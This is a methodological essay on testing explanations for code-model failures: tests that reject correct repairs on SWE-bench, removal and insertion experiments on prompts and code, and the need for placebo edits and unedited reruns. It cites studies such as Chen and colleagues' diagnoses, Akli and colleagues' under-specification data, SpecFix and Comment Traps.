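The results for function names show why the type of error matters. On mMBPP+, a set of 399 short Python problems, GPT-4 Turbo lost 42.9 points when the function had a standard name and 19.0 when the instructions were missing. This difference alone does not show that the model gets more of the task's meaning from the name than from the instructions. A model that has lost the meaning should mostly write programs that run but give wrong answers. The share of such failures rose when the instructions were missing, but with a standard name it fell by 31 points, while the share of crashes and other runtime errors rose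 by 32. Some of the increase in runtime errors may come from mismatched names, since GPT-4 Turbo still used the benchmark's original name in 7.2% of cases. If the tests call `func`, they will reject those programs even when the logic is right. Gupta and colleagues take the reappearance of the original names as a sign that the model had memorised the problems.

In Java, adding to the prompt a block of code that never runs, an edit meant to preserve meaning, raised GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate on 55 problems from 43.6% to 61.8%. The model wrapped its functions in an invented class less often after the edit. Llama-3 made the same mistake on all 55 problems when the code syntax was missing, but it also solved none with the full prompt. Its total effects in Java are therefore all zero and do not show whether it used the instructions.

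### Faulty tests as a rival cause

All of these measurements rely on the tests to identify failures. Among the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 19 agents solved, Mehtiyev and Assunção identified 12 that require changing at most ten lines in one file. The benchmark's annotators had judged that an engineer could complete each one in under an hour.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches (proposed code changes) with the reference patch, the project developers' own repair. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten failures to poor architectural judgement, meaning that the agent made its repair in the wrong part of the program. In matplotlib-23476, for example, a figure's resolution doubles each time a user saves and reloads it on certain screens. The agent changed four files that control the display,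 whereas the reference patch changes what the program saves. In one of the other two failures, the agent lacked knowledge of the typesetting language TeX, and in the other it abandoned a correct fix.

That explanation is plausible, but comparing a repair with one accepted answer can make a valid alternative look like a mistake. The 12 tasks also have more tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing. They average 2.4 such tests, compared with 1.2 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. A task with more tests may be more demanding, or there may be more chances for a test to require something the description leaves out.

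One of the 12, django-10999, seems to have this fault. It comes from the Django bug report *Fix parse_duration() for some negative durations*, about a function that converts text such as "01:30" into a length of time. The reporter proposes a one-line change that would let the function accept "00:-01:-01". In the comments, two maintainers decide that a minus sign after a colon is invalid, and one adds that a minus sign at the front should apply to the whole value. The benchmark gives agents the report without the comments, so an agent that adopts the reporter's line follows the report but produces behaviour the maintainers ruled out. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the failure as using the issue's fix when a redesign was needed, and count it as poor architectural judgement.

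Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. In one example, the issue report mentions negative hours but the tests also cover negative minutes. They don't name the task, but the details fit django-10999. They say they were deliberately strict, and a more lenient reviewer might expect an agent to work out the right behaviour.

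OpenAI's audit doesn't show whether the other 11 tasks are flawed, because none of the tasks OpenAI names is among the 12. Of the 138 tasks it audited, 35.5% had tests that require particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description. In sympy-18199, for example, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three. If the 12 were typical of the tasks in these audits, about four would be flawed at Brand and Denain's rate and about seven at OpenAI's, but the rates don't identify which ones.

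METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the tests, considering it fairly reasonable to assume that they never reject a repair a maintainer would accept, partly because people had already screened the tasks. This assumption could hold for nearly all 500 tasks and still often fail for the ones that nobody solves. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

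### Separating a bad test from a bad repair

Many failure analyses decide between these explanations by reading tests or failed runs. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) inspects the tests as part of its procedure. It found that in django-14771, Gemini had passed an option to Python as two list items, which works equally well, but the test requires one combined item. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a language model read each failed run and attributed the failure to either the agent or the task. Such readings are useful for identifying possible causes, which an experiment can then check.

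When a language model flagged a test as too demanding, Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write a repair that followed the description but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail. They called the test faulty only if it rejected this repair. The method still relied on language models to assess whether the repair was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 cases without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 of them both agreed that the description and code left the disputed detail open.

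Rerunning the tests or the agents can then separate the two explanations, because they make different predictions:

| Change | If the test demands something unstated | If the agent repairs the wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the saved patches without the disputed check | Some now pass | They still fail |
| State the missing behaviour and rerun the agent | Pass rate rises | Little change |
| Name the part of the code to repair and rerun the agent | Little change | Pass rate rises |

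Regrading takes the least work of these, and chance has little effect on the result because the code stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this for 20 tasks on which they could disable every disputed check, and 30% of the failed patches then passed. But removing a check can only make passing easier, so this result is evidence against the test only if there is separate evidence that the check was unfair.

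They also added missing requirements to descriptions, taking care not to reveal the solution, and left nearly all the tests unchanged. The small model's successes on these tasks rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts, compared with no change on tasks that they reran unaltered. On one task, adding one sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. The unaltered tasks rule out chance as the main explanation, but they had no text added, so they don't show the effect of a longer description by itself.

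A rise in the pass rate also does not show whether a better model could have inferred the requirement. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that agents solved many more tasks when they received a correct formal specification, but gained nothing from writing their own. The original descriptions may have been incomplete, or the agents may have been poor at working out what the descriptions implied.

For django-10999, the added sentence could specify that a leading minus sign applies to the whole duration. For matplotlib-23476, the more informative edit would identify the fault as being in how the figure saves its state, without specifying what to change. If the agents then succeed, that would support the architectural explanation.

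A pass after such an edit still needs checking, because tests can also accept incorrect repairs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed. But stronger tests can reject correct repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch.

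The comparison should use the agents that originally failed, with and without the added sentence. A newer model's success on one of the 12 tasks would not be enough, because a model can pass an unfair test by using memorized details that the description doesn't make clear. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. On django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from Django's later release notes.

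## Removing a suspected cause from the prompt and regenerating the code

In a removal test, researchers take the suspected cause out of a failing case and check whether the error goes away. Chen and colleagues, who found the anagram program, ran these tests on all the failures they collected. They say the experiments prove that the reasons they identified caused the errors.

### From a diagnosis to an edited question

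The researchers tested an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 at a temperature of zero. Both models are long out of date. The problems came from HumanEval-X, which has 164 short problems in both Python and Java, and CoderEval, which has 169 functions from open-source projects in the same two languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed to compile or crashed and kept those that ran but gave a wrong answer.

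Four researchers compared each faulty program with a correct one. For HumanEval-X, they usually got the correct version from ChatRepair, a tool that has a model revise code repeatedly in response to test failures, because its repairs stay closer to the faulty program than the benchmark's own solution does. Each researcher proposed a reason for the mistake, and the four discussed these until they agreed, with a fifth person to settle disputes. They edited the question to remove that reason and had the model write the code again. If the new code passed every test, they counted the reason as validated.

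The revised version of their paper lists 292 verified cases under six reasons.

| Reason | Cases | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading specification | 143 (49%) | Reword the confusing phrase | "same characters" becomes "same set of unique characters" |
| Poor input-output examples | 48 (16%) | Add an example | Give the expected output for the number 0 |
| Overlooked edge case | 43 (15%) | Ask for full coverage | Add "You must consider all possible cases" |
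| Misleading function signature | 20 (7%) | Rename the function or its inputs | `remove_duplicates` becomes `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce` |
| Position in the prompt | 18 (6%) | Move the overlooked requirement | Put the rule about the letter y earlier |
| Incorrect trained knowledge | 20 (7%) | None | Compare the Python and Java programs |

Chen and colleagues did not run a removal test on the 20 cases they attributed to incorrect trained knowledge. They looked for built-in functions that have the same name in Python and Java but behave differently, such as `split` and `round`. If a Python program handled the result as though the Java function had produced it, they concluded that training had led the model to confuse the two. The comparison is a good clue, but it is observational, and they had no access to either model's training data. Adding an explanation of Python's `split` to the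 prompt would test a narrower claim. If the error then disappeared, the model had lacked that fact or failed to use it, but its training on Java might not have caused the error.

### What else the edits changed

For the other five reasons, the researchers did intervene, but their edits may have changed more than the suspected factor. The renamed function is the clearest example. The task was to write a function that removes every element occurring more than once in a list. Gemini's program kept one copy of each, as the name `remove_duplicates` suggests. The new name, `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, is no longer misleading, but it also repeats the full requirement just where the model starts writing. Either change could have fixed the code. A neutral name such as `process_list` would have removed the misleading hint without adding a helpful one.

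One question asks how many even and how many odd digits a number has. The model's Java program looped only while the number was above zero, so it never counted the single digit of 0. Chen and colleagues added an example with the input 0 and its correct output, and the new program handled 0. But this edit gave the model the failing input and its answer, which might repair many failures whatever their cause. The code would have been right if the question had included this example, but that is weak evidence that the other examples had misled the model.

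The same failure could also have counted as an overlooked edge case, with "You must consider all possible cases" as the edit. Because that sentence contains no facts about the task, code that passes after the edit shows that the model could already handle the missing case. But a general instruction to be thorough might also reduce other kinds of mistakes, so the pass is weaker evidence about which mistake the edit corrected.

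Moving a sentence within the prompt comes closest to changing only one thing. In one vowel-counting problem, y counts as a vowel only at the end of a word. Gemini's program counted every y and then subtracted one if the word ended in y, which is nearly the reverse of the rule. After the researchers moved the rule earlier without rewording it, the new program applied it correctly. Where moving a sentence would have changed the meaning, they left it in place and added "note that", so a correct program after that edit is not evidence about the effect of position.

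For the largest group, the misleading specifications, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases with an instruction to keep the meaning. The researchers dropped a case if most of them thought the meaning had changed. This check could miss added information, because they had agreed on what each question required before they read the paraphrases. They took "same characters" and "same set of unique characters" to mean the same thing, although the second phrase also states the fact that the model got wrong.

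### What the passes leave open

Even an edit that removes only the suspected cause needs a comparison. Chen and colleagues report no placebo edits, no reruns of the unedited questions and no count of the diagnoses that failed validation.

The missing count matters most. If 90% of the proposed reasons had passed, the diagnoses would look impressive, whereas 20% might be no better than editing at random. The pass rate can't be calculated from the published totals of 305 mistakes and 292 verified reasons, because one program can have several of each. GPT-4's code for CoderEval contained 50 mistakes and got 61 verified reasons, so at least some of those programs have more than one verified reason. If separate edits each repaired the same program, the model may have needed two factors together to go wrong, as a later section discusses, or nearly any edit might have repaired it.

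Trying more edits per failure also raises the chance that at least one will produce passing code, even if the edits are arbitrary. The researchers had GPT-4 produce varied paraphrases of the sentences they suspected, and they moved overlooked requirements earlier and later in the question. If an arbitrary edit repaired a failure 10% of the time, two independent edits would produce at least one pass 19% of the time, and five would do so 41% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of edits per case.

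The choice of failures may also have made passes more likely. On HumanEval-X, the researchers excluded programs that ChatRepair could not fix within 30 trials. The remaining failures were ones a model could already repair with some feedback, and these are probably easier to turn into passes by other means too.

Chen and colleagues later used the agreed reasons as an answer key, so any errors in validation would carry over into that part of the study. They asked GPT-4 to diagnose 216 of the failures and scored it with F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The average F1 rose from 0.35 with a basic prompt to 0.58 when GPT-4 had the definitions of the six reasons and tools for gathering information. These scores measure how well GPT-4 reproduces the researchers' diagnoses, so they provide little evidence about causes unless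 those diagnoses are correct.

### How often an untargeted edit repairs a failure

The missing baseline is how often an edit repairs a failure when it isn't aimed at a diagnosed cause. Readers can estimate this rate from the data in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to measure how much worse models do when prompts get worse.

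They used HumanEval and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with long descriptions, explicit input limits and several worked examples. GPT-5-mini made three altered versions of nearly every problem. One had vaguer wording, such as "arrange" for "sort", and less informative names. Another lacked one constraint, and the third had typos and untidy formatting. Ten models then each wrote one program per version at temperature zero.

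These edits repaired some failures, even though nobody had diagnosed any failures beforehand and two of the three kinds of edit make the prompt less informative. The repair rate is the number of tasks that flipped from fail to pass divided by the number that failed with the original prompt. Akli and colleagues report the flips and the original pass rates, so the number of original failures has to be calculated from the pass rates.

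Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed 85.4% of the 164 HumanEval problems, and seven of its failures became passes when the wording was vaguer:

failing tasks = 164 × (1 − 0.854) ≈ 24, and repair rate = 7 / 24 ≈ 29%.

Claude Sonnet 4 passed 51.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and 52 of its failures became passes:

failing tasks = 1,055 × (1 − 0.511) ≈ 516, and repair rate = 52 / 516 ≈ 10%.

The 29% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 24 failures. Across all ten models, the same calculation gives 79 repairs out of 441 failures (18%) on HumanEval, with individual models ranging from 11% to 33%. On LiveCodeBench, it gives 411 out of about 7,970 (5%), with a range of 2% to 12%. Weak models have the lowest rates on LiveCodeBench, presumably because most of their failures are far from a correct solution.

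These figures can't be subtracted from Chen and colleagues' results, which come from other models and don't include a validation rate. They show, however, that a single pass after an edit is weak evidence that the edit removed the cause of the error. HumanEval-X contains the HumanEval problems, and on those problems, vaguer wording that didn't target any suspected cause repaired about one failure in six, though it broke many more programs than it repaired. An edit that kept the prompt equally clear, or made it clearer, would probably repair more than 18%.

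### Misleading cues, or a jolt to the output

Akli and colleagues think that many of these edits worked by removing something that had misled the model. In one LiveCodeBench problem, roads connect several cities, and the program must find the shortest journey that visits them all. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest route between two cities. The first program subtracted the longest single road instead and returned 14 instead of 11. Given a prompt without the line that limits road lengths to between 1 and 10⁹, the model used the correct method. Akli and colleagues suggest that the large number, next to a warning about overflow in the example, had led the model to use the wrong formula.

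In another problem, people exchange the currency of one country for that of the next. The model's program worked through the countries backwards and so missed chains of exchanges. When the prompt used "entities" and "resources" instead, the program worked forwards and passed. Akli and colleagues suggest that the word "currency" brings to mind financial conversions, which people tend to think through in reverse.

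These explanations may be right. Another possibility is that almost any change to a prompt leads the model to generate slightly different code, which sometimes passes when the task is borderline. In that case, the original wording may not have misled the model.

Several of the paper's numbers fit the rival explanation well. On LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording repaired 411 programs and broke 430. Akli and colleagues interpret this balance as two opposing effects that cancel out, because some prompts lose useful information and others lose a misleading cue. But an edit with no effect would also produce it. If a task has a 30% chance of passing under any reasonable wording, the chance that it fails first and then passes is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, the same as the chance that it passes first and then fails. On HumanEval, by contrast, vaguer wording repaired 79 programs and broke 195, so it must have done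 harm there.

The prompts with typos are close to a placebo, because they keep most of the original cues. Akli and colleagues count 1,001 flips from fail to pass on LiveCodeBench, of which 411 followed vaguer wording and 294 followed a deleted constraint. The other 296 appear to come from the prompts with typos, since the remaining flips in both directions add up to almost exactly the change in pass rates that the paper reports for those prompts. Typos would then have repaired 3.7% of failures, the same share as deleting a constraint, compared with 5.2% for vaguer wording. The 1.5-point difference may come from removing misleading cues, or from changing more of the text.

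Akli and colleagues emphasize that some tasks improved for several models. Vaguer wording repaired the code of at least two models on 69 LiveCodeBench tasks, and deleting a constraint did so on 27. Chance could produce similar numbers even if nothing were wrong with those prompts. If each model's repairs fell on tasks at random, about 58 tasks would have two or more repairs from vaguer wording and about 31 from deleted constraints. Borderline tasks would get more than their share of repairs, which would raise both figures. The 15 tasks on which vaguer wording helped three or more models are more suggestive of a problem with the prompts, since chance alone would produce about six.

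The researchers also read 106 repaired cases by hand to find the mechanism in each. They attributed the repair to random variation, or found no link to the edit, in only seven. However, they already knew that each case had been repaired, and it is usually possible to find some connection between a changed word and a changed program. In 12 of the 52 cases from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they explained the repair by saying that a new function name or a rephrased input description led the model to rewrite part of its code, which also corrected a bug. It is hard to tell whether those specific edits mattered or whether any change to the prompt could have had the same effect.

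Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and write that confirming the causes will require controlled experiments. For the road problem, such an experiment could generate many programs from each of three prompts: the original, one without the limit on road lengths, and one without some other constraint, such as the limit on the number of cities. If the limit on road lengths caused the error, the wrong formula should become rarer only when that limit is removed.

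### A targeted rewording against a generic one

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this design. Its tool, SpecFix, has a model write 20 programs for the same question and groups those that behave alike. More than one group suggests that the question is ambiguous. SpecFix also checks each group against the examples in the question. If no program matches them, it has the model repair one. It then asks the model for the smallest rewording of the question that would lead to the matching programs and rule out the others.

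One question asks for a program that deletes repeated connections from a network. All 20 programs by the model DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy of each connection, although an example in the question showed that every copy should be deleted. Gemini misread `remove_duplicates` in the same way. After SpecFix added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", DeepSeek-V3 produced the correct behaviour every time. This change from 0% to 100% correct over repeated samples is much stronger evidence than one failure followed by one pass. The example in the question already contained the information that SpecFix added.

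Jia and colleagues compared SpecFix with a generic rewrite, in which the model decides whether a question is ambiguous and, if so, rewrites it to match the most likely reading. The table covers the questions that both methods changed, which come from HumanEval+ and a similar collection, MBPP+. Each pass rate is based on ten programs per question.

| Model and collection | Questions | Original | Generic rewrite | SpecFix |
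|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval+ | 17 | 34.1% | 29.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP+ | 48 | 38.8% | 39.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | 8 | 36.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MBPP+ | 29 | 53.2% | 42.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 50 | 50.8% | 53.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 104 | 54.9% | 53.5% | 61.2% |

At least for these models, the pass rate depended on the content of the rewrite, not just on rewording the prompt. The generic rewrite made little difference in most rows and lowered the rate by almost 11 points in one. SpecFix did better than both the original and the generic rewrite in five of the six comparisons, and the exception has only eight questions.

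The generic rewrite is not a true placebo, because it was also meant to remove the ambiguity and could have succeeded. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, SpecFix also made questions 66% longer on average, while the generic rewrite made them 4% shorter. This difference in length is unlikely to explain SpecFix's gain. A third method, which appends the model's answers to its own clarifying questions, made the prompts 262% longer. On the 59 questions that both this method and SpecFix changed, it raised GPT-4o's pass rate by less than one percentage point, compared with 12 for SpecFix.

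### Why a rerun and a placebo are both needed

An unedited rerun shows how often the model would have succeeded on a second try. It is useful even at a temperature of zero, because repeated runs often differ in practice, although Akli and colleagues say that they give identical results. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build websites, had two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero under identical conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. A single short function should vary less, because an agent's run has many steps in which small differences can grow, but a researcher has to measure this.

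Rerunning an unchanged prompt doesn't show how much the act of editing it affects the code, so a placebo edit is needed to measure that. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used placebos to test a related question, whether small models repair their code better when they receive information about the error. One placebo kept the layout of the feedback but removed its content. Another gave the model error information from a different task. In 40 hard cases with four attempts each, at least one program passed the visible tests in 10 cases with the real feedback and in 12 with the empty layout. Without the placebo, a researcher could have credited the feedback for all 10 successes. The sample is too small to show that the real feedback and the empty layout are equivalent, and the result may not hold for larger models, since those tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

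Content did seem to matter in İşcan's earlier experiment, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which used placebos with the same template and number of bullet points as the real feedback. The model benefited from seeing a concrete input on which its program had failed and the result of running the program on it, rather than from seeing its faulty code again.

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compares all three conditions using the same logic, but edits the faulty code instead of the prompt. For 177 failed programs by three models, Jha used the tests to find the most suspicious lines and had the model rewrite only those. In the placebo condition, the model rewrote an equally long stretch of code somewhere else. In the third condition, it started again from the original question without seeing the failure. Each program got 16 attempts per condition.

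| Condition | Successful attempts | Programs repaired at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the suspicious lines | 4.3% | 12 |
| Rewrite other lines of the same length | 1.1% | 2 |
| Start again | 10.1% | 49 |

The comparison with the placebo suggests that the location of the edit mattered, although the difference was not reliable for any one of the three models. The comparison with fresh attempts shows that the targeted edit was still a poor way to get working code. Someone who had tried only the targeted edit would have had 12 repaired programs and a plausible explanation for each. The targeted edit did badly partly because the model reproduced the deleted lines exactly in 48.9% of attempts.

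Jha also found that a placebo can be too weak. In an early version of the experiment, the randomly chosen stretch of code sometimes fell entirely within a comment, where changes can't affect how the program runs. The corrected version chose only from lines of working code. A placebo edit to a prompt can be too weak in the same way if it changes only a polite opening that is irrelevant to the task.

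### A removal test with controls

In Chen and colleagues' study, this would mean running every diagnosed failure under three conditions: the targeted edit, a placebo edit and the unedited prompt. Here is a possible placebo, similar in size and kind, for each of the five types of edit they used.

| Targeted edit | Possible placebo edit |
|---|---|
| Reword "same characters" | Reword "check if" in the same sentence |
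| Add the expected output for 0 | Add the expected output for 45, which the faulty program already handles |
| Add "You must consider all possible cases" | Add "You must write code that is easy to read" |
| Rename the function to state the requirement | Give an input an equally long new name and leave the function's name alone |
| Move the rule about y to an earlier place | Move another sentence by the same distance |

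The researcher should write down the diagnosis, the edits and the predicted error before generating any new code. The targeted and placebo conditions should have the same number of edits, because the condition with more tries has a better chance of passing by luck. Each condition also needs repeated generations, and the number depends on how large an effect the researcher hopes to detect (see the section on random variation). At temperature zero, repeated runs of one prompt may give the same program, so it is more useful to write several versions of both the targeted edit and the placebo.

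Suppose that, for the anagram question, 20 of 100 programs pass with the unedited prompt, 25 with the placebo and 70 with the targeted edit. Editing the prompt seems to make little difference in itself, while the change to "same characters" adds about 45 points. If the placebo had also reached 70, the improvement would have had nothing to do with that phrase. If all three had stayed near 20, the results would not support the original diagnosis, but Chen and colleagues' rule would still have validated it about one time in five, whenever the new program passed.

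Even if the edit clearly outperforms the placebo, some doubt about the diagnosis remains, because the edit may have fixed the code for another reason. When the first edit added information, a second targeted edit can help narrow down the reason. For `remove_duplicates`, the neutral name would be the fourth condition. If the neutral name works as well as the informative one, the old name was misleading the model. If only the informative name works, the model needed the requirement repeated.

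The report of the experiment should list every diagnosis, including those that failed. Testing 292 cases under three conditions, with ten programs per condition, requires 8,760 short programs, which a computer can generate and test automatically. This takes much less work than having four people read every failure and agree on a reason for it.

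## Adding a suspected cause, and assigning it at random

An insertion test is the reverse of a removal test. The researcher starts with a task that the model usually gets right, adds the suspected cause and checks whether the predicted error appears. For the anagram error, the researcher changes "the same set of letters" in the prompt to "the same characters" and counts how many of the new programs compare letter counts.

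A clear rise would show that the phrase can produce the error. It would not show how many errors in ordinary use come from such phrases, because that also depends on how often people write them. If the factor never prevents an error and has the same effect wherever it occurs, then

share of errors due to the factor = (how common the factor is × its effect) / overall error rate.

Suppose an ambiguous phrase raises the failure rate from 20% to 60%, but only 2% of prompts contain one. The overall failure rate is then 20.8%, and the phrase accounts for 0.8 points of that, about 4% of all failures. Adding the phrase to prompts can measure the increase it causes, but not its share of existing failures. A removal test can show whether the phrase mattered in existing failures, but not what it would do to tasks that now pass. Both tests need a placebo edit and reruns of the unedited prompts.

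### Planting a bug in unfinished code

Programming assistants often have to continue code that someone else began, and that code may contain a bug. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) deliberately added such bugs to the reference solutions to HumanEval problems by reversing one operator at a time, for instance changing `+` to `-` or `>=` to `<`. They kept an altered solution only if it failed the tests. Then they cut it off at or after the altered line and had a model finish it. Cutting at different lines gave them 1,896 unfinished programs from 107 problems.

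One problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The reference solution goes through every pair of positions and uses `!=` to skip pairs where both positions are the same. If `==` replaces `!=`, the program compares each number only with itself.

CodeGen-2B-mono, an early code model, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the original code and 3.1% of the time when it continued the altered code. The paper's abstract describes this as a drop of more than 50%, but the relative drop was about 94%. With no code to continue, the model passed 9.3% of the time, more often than with the altered code. Real bugs had a similar effect. For 292 pairs of contest submissions, each pairing a rejected and an accepted program from the same person, the pass rate was 37.8% after the first half of the accepted program and 4.3% after the first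 half of the rejected one.

These models are long out of date, but the design has a more lasting problem. The tests ran on the whole program, including the planted bug, so a model could fail by writing exactly the code that would have been right after the original beginning. When Dinh and colleagues read CodeGen's failures, they found that in 90% of the unfinished programs the model had not reacted to the changed operator. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the model failed to work around a bug. It sometimes succeeded, as when it added a `continue` statement that made the program correct after `!=` was changed to `==`. To find out whether an existing bug leads a model to write a new one, a researcher has to put the bug where it can't fail the tests by itself.

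### Lines that once contained a bug

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each buggy line, had them write the next line, and compared it with the old bug and the developers' fix. They did not add a suspected cause to the code, although the title seems to suggest that they did. GPT-4o reproduced the fix exactly in 151 cases and the bug exactly in 152.

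Those 152 make up 83% of the lines that Guo and colleagues classed as buggy for GPT-4o. The abstract gives an average of 44.44% for the seven models, although the counts in the results table come to about 40%. A single completed line can't be run against tests, so Guo and colleagues classified lines by text similarity, and a correct line in unfamiliar wording may count as buggy or irrelevant.

GPT-4 matched the correct line exactly in 12.3% of these cases, compared with 29.9% for ordinary lines of the same type, mostly from the same files. This comparison is observational and uses different lines of code, so the gap may arise because the lines that developers got wrong are harder to write. In one example, the developer assigned `p1`'s path to the second of two variables, where `p2`'s belonged. A model could make the same mistake without having seen the original.

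But memorisation is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o. On a newer collection of bugs, which its training data was less likely to include, exact copies made up only 21% of its buggy lines. For the small model Gemma-7B, the share was 15% on the old collection and 19% on the new one. The two collections differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Flawed code beside the new code

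A bug in a comment can't make a program fail, because the computer doesn't run comments. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this fact to avoid the problem in Dinh and colleagues' design. They collected 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of defect, had found a flaw. They cut out the flawed code, turned it into a comment and put it back at one of 11 positions near the gap. Two programming assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, then filled the gap using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CodeQL checked whether the original flaw had returned.

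Without the comment, the flaw returned in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files, depending on the assistant and model. With the comment, the count rose by an average of 21% to 25%. The largest rise was 58%, from 416 files to 658, when Copilot had the comment three lines below the gap. Many of these flaws are minor, since 340 of the 1,000 affect only how easy the code is to maintain.

Huang and colleagues also tested a placebo comment of the same length, which contained unrelated code without defects. It led to fewer flaws than the flawed comment did. But the two comments differ in relevance as well as quality, because the flawed one is a complete answer to the task. A commented-out copy of the corrected code would have been a better control, since it would differ from the flawed comment only in the flaw.

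They did measure how common the factor is, which few insertion studies do. In 6,403 popular Python projects, 13.1% of files contained commented-out code, and CodeQL found a defect in that code in 18.6% of the files it could check. Flawed comments therefore occur in roughly 2.4% of files. For Copilot with GPT-4o, the flawed comment raised the rate from 39.4% to an average of 48.3%, an effect of 8.9 points. Applying the formula gives

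0.024 × 8.9 / 39.6 ≈ 0.5% of flaws.

This figure is rough because the 39.4% comes from places where a person had already made the mistake. It is probably too high, since a flawed comment in a real file is seldom a ready-made answer to the next task. So a factor that raises the number of flaws by more than a fifth when a researcher inserts it may still explain very few of the flaws that occur naturally.

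### A test on recent coding agents

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with flawed and corrected versions of the same code. The researchers took known memory faults in C and C++ projects, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and removed the code around each fault. An agent had to write the missing part from a short description. Other code in the project did a similar job, and the researchers prepared one version of it with the necessary safety check and one without.

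They also checked that the edit alone couldn't change the result. In each version of the project, they ran an input known to trigger the fault, first with the original faulty code restored and then with the developers' fix. The faulty code failed and the fix passed in both versions. Any difference between the agents' results must therefore come from what the agents wrote.

All five models, including the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote safe code less often when the similar code was unsafe. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. Code counted as safe if the project could be built and the triggering input no longer exposed the fault, even if the code did the wrong job.

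Because every project contained one version or the other, the 35.4 points combine the harm from the unsafe example with the help from the safe one. In a second experiment that separated the two effects, three of the models wrote 96 small web applications in folders that had safe neighbouring applications, unsafe ones or none. Unsafe neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 points, and safe neighbours raised it by 4.4. These effects may be much smaller because the agents didn't need the neighbouring applications for their tasks.

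This experiment also had a good placebo, in which the neighbours' security flaws were of kinds that could not arise in the new application. The changes were then small and went in both directions. This suggests that bad code in general does little harm and that the agents mainly reproduce flaws that fit the task.

Afterwards, Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to explain the unsafe code they had written. On average, 76.5% of the explanations cited similar unsafe code as the example the agent had followed. This agrees with the experiment, but on its own it would be just another after-the-fact interpretation of a failure. The agents' reviews of their code are more informative. When asked whether it contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific fault in 69.9% of cases, so most of these errors can't be explained by ignorance of the fault.

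The 20 pairs of tasks do not show how often this happens in practice. Of 804 faults that developers had fixed by changing a single function, 253 had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand and used 20. An agent may also copy bugs from its own earlier edits, which requires a different kind of test.

### Making clear requirements ambiguous

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Orchid, the largest insertion test of prompt wording so far. This benchmark has four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 Python tasks, 164 from HumanEval+ and 1,140 from BigCodeBench. The ambiguity can lie in a single word, the grammar, the meaning of a phrase or a missing detail. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the versions and screened them for up to five rounds. People then checked 1,312 of the 5,216 versions, which took more than 246 hours.

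Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, wrote five programs for each version. Yang and colleagues used the same tests to grade programs written for the clear and ambiguous versions. The pass rate fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and by 32.4 at most. The table shows the results for the 164 BigCodeBench tasks that people had checked, and gives changes in percentage points.

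| Model | Clear version | Ambiguous word | Ambiguous grammar | Ambiguous phrase | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 6.2% | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 42.8% | −3.2 | +1.7 | −7.6 | +0.1 |
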